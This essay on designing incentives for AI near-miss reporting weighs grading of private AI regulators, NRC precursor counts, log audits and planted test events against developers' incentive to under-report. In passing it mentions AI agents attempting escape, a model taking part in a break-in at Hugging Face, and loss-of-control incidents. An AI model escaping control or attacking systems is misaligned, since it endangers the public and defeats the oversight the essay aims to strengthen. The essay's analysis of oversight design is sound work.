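Grading doesn't have to destroy reporting, at least in theory. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, built a model in which people report their own harmful acts to an authority that will penalise them for it. Each person who has committed such an act can report it and pay a certain penalty, *r*. Alternatively, he can stay silent, in which case the authority examines him with probability *p* and, if it does, imposes a larger penalty, *s*. Assuming he cares only about the average cost, he reports if

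*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

Suppose the penalty for concealment is $20 million and the authority discovers 5% of concealed events. Concealing an event then costs $1 million on average, so people will report if reporting costs them no more than that. Kaplow and Shavell show that the best policy sets the penalty for reporting, *r*, equal to the expected penalty for concealment, *p* × *s*. People are then just as reluctant to do harm as they would be without the option of reporting, and the authority saves money because it need not examine those who have confessed.

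If grading a private regulator on its near-miss reports costs it an average of $3 million in lost business per report, a 5% chance of a $20 million penalty for hiding one isn't enough to make reporting worthwhile. The government could raise the chance of discovery to 15%, raise the penalty to $60 million, or make the grade matter less.

But the condition has to hold for everyone who can stop a report. A large fine on the developer may not persuade an engineer who fears for her job. Kaplow and Shavell also point out that some people know from their circumstances that detection is unlikely, and others underestimate the penalty or don't realise what they have done. All of this could apply to a near miss inside a laboratory. Without a victim or an outside witness, *p* may be close to zero, and then almost any downside to reporting is enough to deter it.

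The model also assumes that people know about their own acts, but an AI developer has to pay for monitoring to learn what its agents did. If the developer must report what it finds but faces no penalty for what it misses, it can fully satisfy the condition while finding less every year.

### The nuclear regulator's count

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used precursors for years to judge performance, mainly its own. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The National Academy of Engineering notes that the programme's main purpose is to estimate the risk from all operating plants together, not from individual ones.

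Precursor counts start with licensee event reports, which federal rules require a nuclear plant to file after certain failures and shutdowns. Analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) screen out most of these reports as minor. In 2024 they screened out 141 of 165 and examined the other 24, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). For the serious events, they use a model of the plant to estimate how likely the event was to lead to reactor core damage. If a pump fails, for instance, they ask what else would have had to go wrong for the core to be damaged.

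The NRC calls an event a significant precursor if that probability was at least one in 1,000. In 2005 the NRC listed "zero events per year" of this kind among its performance measures. A later NRC paper kept that measure and added a limit of one significant adverse trend in the industry's safety. The agency also uses significant precursors in its reports to Congress, including the one that justifies its budget.

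The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is judged partly by a precursor count, and no evidence suggests that this has ruined reporting. Several features probably help. The reports are mandatory, and the NRC stations its own inspectors at the plants, so a serious failure is hard to hide. The plant doesn't decide how severe the event was. And because the measure covers the whole industry, no single plant loses much by adding to the count.

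The arrangement still has weaknesses. NRC staff calculate the severity of the events by which others judge the NRC, and an estimate just under one in 1,000 keeps the count at zero. In its *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (2021), the NRC cited ten years of declining precursors as evidence that its oversight remained effective. That may well be right, but the decline supports it only if detection and reporting held steady. Meeting a target of zero also provides little information when zero is the normal result. Only 26 events exceeded the threshold from 1969 to 2005, fewer than one a year.

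AI has nothing comparable to the NRC's plant models. Engineers know how a reactor's pumps, valves and generators depend on each other, but nobody can calculate with similar confidence how close a blocked escape by an AI agent came to killing 50 people. Someone therefore has to judge the severity, and in practice that will often be the developer.

### The multitask problem

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom give the best theoretical reason to expect grading to do harm. Their *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers someone who divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, for example, the teacher will put more effort into raising them and less into encouraging curiosity.

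In the simplest case, both tasks draw on the same limited supply of effort, and an extra hour on either is equally tiring. The worker will then spend every hour on the task that pays more. If the employer can't measure curiosity, they can't reward it, so even a small bonus for test scores will lead the worker to put all their effort into those. An employer who needs the unmeasured task done should therefore pay a flat wage, as long as the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus.

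A private regulator also has two tasks, to help its clients prevent precursor events and to get them to find and report the ones that happen. A grade based on low totals rewards prevention but, unlike the teacher's bonus, penalises finding and reporting. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning would suggest ignoring the total altogether.

The two models disagree less than they appear to. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the government can discover concealed events often enough to deter concealment. The flat wage is best when the employer can't observe the neglected task at all. So whether a government can safely attach consequences to precursor reports depends largely on whether it can find unreported events. If it can't, a flat wage also has a problem, because a private regulator that faced no consequences would have an incentive to please the developers who pay it. The government would have to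 judge the regulator on something other than precursor reports.

### Designs that might work

| Design | What it improves | What could still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate body receives voluntary reports | Reports no longer affect the grade | Readers guess which developer reported | The government needs another basis for grading |
| Scores from logs or audits | Nobody has to volunteer the information | Developers log less | Access, computing and expert staff |
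| Scores on investigation and repair | Extra reports don't lower the grade | Developers report only what they can fix | Slow, disputable judgements |
| Mandatory thresholds with penalties for concealment | Silence becomes risky | Developers rate events just below the threshold | Inspectors able to find concealed events |
| Checks for missing reports | Candour becomes measurable | The check misses unfamiliar kinds of event | A second, independent source of events |

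A separate body, like NASA's reporting system, could collect near-miss reports and share the lessons without having any say over licences. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, it can be better to give easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, which supports this separation. The federal bill would instead send mandatory reports to the official who licenses IVOs. It would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive them and sue developers for penalties.

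The separation would have to cover the private regulator too. Under the federal bill, an IVO can ask for a developer's unredacted records, so it would see many near misses whether or not the developer reported them elsewhere. The law would need to bar anyone from passing counts of these near misses to the licensing official for use in a grade. Even then, a developer might not report near misses for fear of a lawsuit.

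De-identification would be much weaker than in aviation, where NASA receives thousands of reports a month from a very large number of people. The federal bill's top tier contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Someone who knows nothing else would have about a one-in-five chance of guessing which company a report concerns, and a mention of the product, the type of customer or the date could identify it. Removing those details would protect the developer, but another developer may need them to find the same flaw.

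Published grades would make this worse. If Birch had two clients and the government published Birch's total of 30 reports, each client could subtract its own and learn how many the other had filed. If Birch had only one client, everyone would know that client's total. The separate body might therefore have to share its findings confidentially among developers and publish only general lessons. The public would then have to trust that somebody was acting on the findings.

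The government could count events from developers' logs and from audits instead of waiting for reports, much as the FAA came to use radar data to detect controllers' errors. Staff then couldn't improve the grade by not reporting events. This would also protect voluntary reports, since the grade wouldn't use them.

Random sampling might work for bank transactions, but it would often miss rare events. If one agent run in 100,000 contains a precursor event, a sample of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing none. Auditors would have to examine about a million runs to expect to find ten. They would need software to search for suspicious runs, and the count would then depend on what the software could detect.

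Investigating incidents is expensive, and the developer may end up paying. The California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* gives the example of METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, so it might miss the same things. An investigator who relies on the company's money and models can still be honest, but may not be able to continue if the company objects.

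Developers would still decide what to log unless the law specified it. A developer that recorded every command its agents ran would look worse than one that kept only summaries. A fair comparison would require common rules on what to record and how long to keep it, which would raise concerns about customers' privacy and trade secrets.

The government could grade private regulators on investigation and repair instead of on the number of reports. It could take a sample of reports and check whether the regulator found the cause, whether the developer tested the remedy, and whether the same failure happened again. Alder's 72 reports wouldn't count against it and would give it more chances to show good work, while Birch would gain nothing by having only 30.

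The federal bill makes an exception for an IVO that had warned of the fault, which gives IVOs a strong reason to write down what they find. But an IVO might also recommend hundreds of changes so that one of them would cover whatever went wrong. Officials would then have to decide whether the warning had been clear enough to act on.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI, suggests related ways to oversee the people who assess AI systems, including regular competence tests, peer review and published disciplinary decisions. Like SB 813's grounds for suspension, these concern how well the assessors work, not how many incidents their clients have.

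All of this takes experts, and Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still find them hard to recruit. Experts will also disagree about whether an investigation was good, so a private regulator that loses its licence will probably challenge the decision in court. Developers could improve a regulator's grade by reporting only problems that are easy to fix. The government could discourage this by choosing the cases itself and including some unreported ones from the logs.

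The government could require developers to report clearly defined serious events and punish concealment heavily, while letting them report lesser near misses through a protected voluntary channel. The chemical industry has similar tiers, and its companies publicly report only the more serious chemical releases. The federal bill would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control, even if it hurt nobody, and fine them up to $1 million a day if they didn't.

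A developer that concealed such an event for a year could owe as much as $365 million. If it thought it had a 2% chance of being caught, silence would cost it $7.3 million on average, which might well exceed the cost of reporting. But the 72 hours, like California's 15 days, start only once the developer has learned of the incident, so developers still benefit from monitoring poorly. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control", so developers could easily decide that an agent had merely behaved unexpectedly.

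A grade could use the same principle as the fine. Suppose a private regulator loses one point for each event its clients report and 50 points for each unreported event that government auditors find, whether or not the client had noticed it. Reporting a known event loses fewer points on average than hiding it if the auditors find more than 2% of unreported events. The private regulator also has a reason to improve its clients' monitoring, because it loses 50 points whenever the auditors find an event that a client missed.

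If auditors found 10% of the unreported events, Alder would lose 72 points for its reported events and about 140 for those the auditors found, or about 212 in all. Birch would lose 30 for its reported events and 850 for those the auditors found, or 880 in all. Alder, the safer private regulator, would then get the better grade. If the auditors found none, the grade would again be a simple count of reports, and Birch would get the better grade. The auditors would have to be independent of both private regulators, and good enough that a developer couldn't hide events from them too.

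The ratio test that revealed unreported injuries on Britain's railways will be hard to apply to AI, because nobody knows the normal ratio of minor to serious AI events. With five large developers, there may also be too few serious events for a stable ratio.

Comparing two independent lists is more promising. Suppose developers report 40 events in a year, auditors searching the logs find 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The developers reported half of the events the auditors found. If they also reported half of the events the auditors missed, there were about 80 events in total. But if both lists tend to contain the most conspicuous events, the true total is higher and the developers reported less than half of it.

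The government could also plant harmless test events. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might test private regulators' procedures by attacking the systems they oversee, and officials would know exactly how many events they had planted. If each private regulator's clients faced 100 test events, Alder's would be expected to report 72 and Birch's 15. Dividing the number of real events reported by those shares gives the correct totals of 100 real events for Alder (72 ÷ 0.72) and 200 for Birch (30 ÷ 0.15).

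Planting events would work only if they looked real. Staff who suspected an exercise would report it promptly, and news of one would travel quickly among so few companies. The government would also need permission to interfere with highly sensitive computer systems, where mistakes could cause a real incident. Officials can only plant the kinds of failure they have already thought of, so a developer could report every planted event and still miss a new kind of failure.
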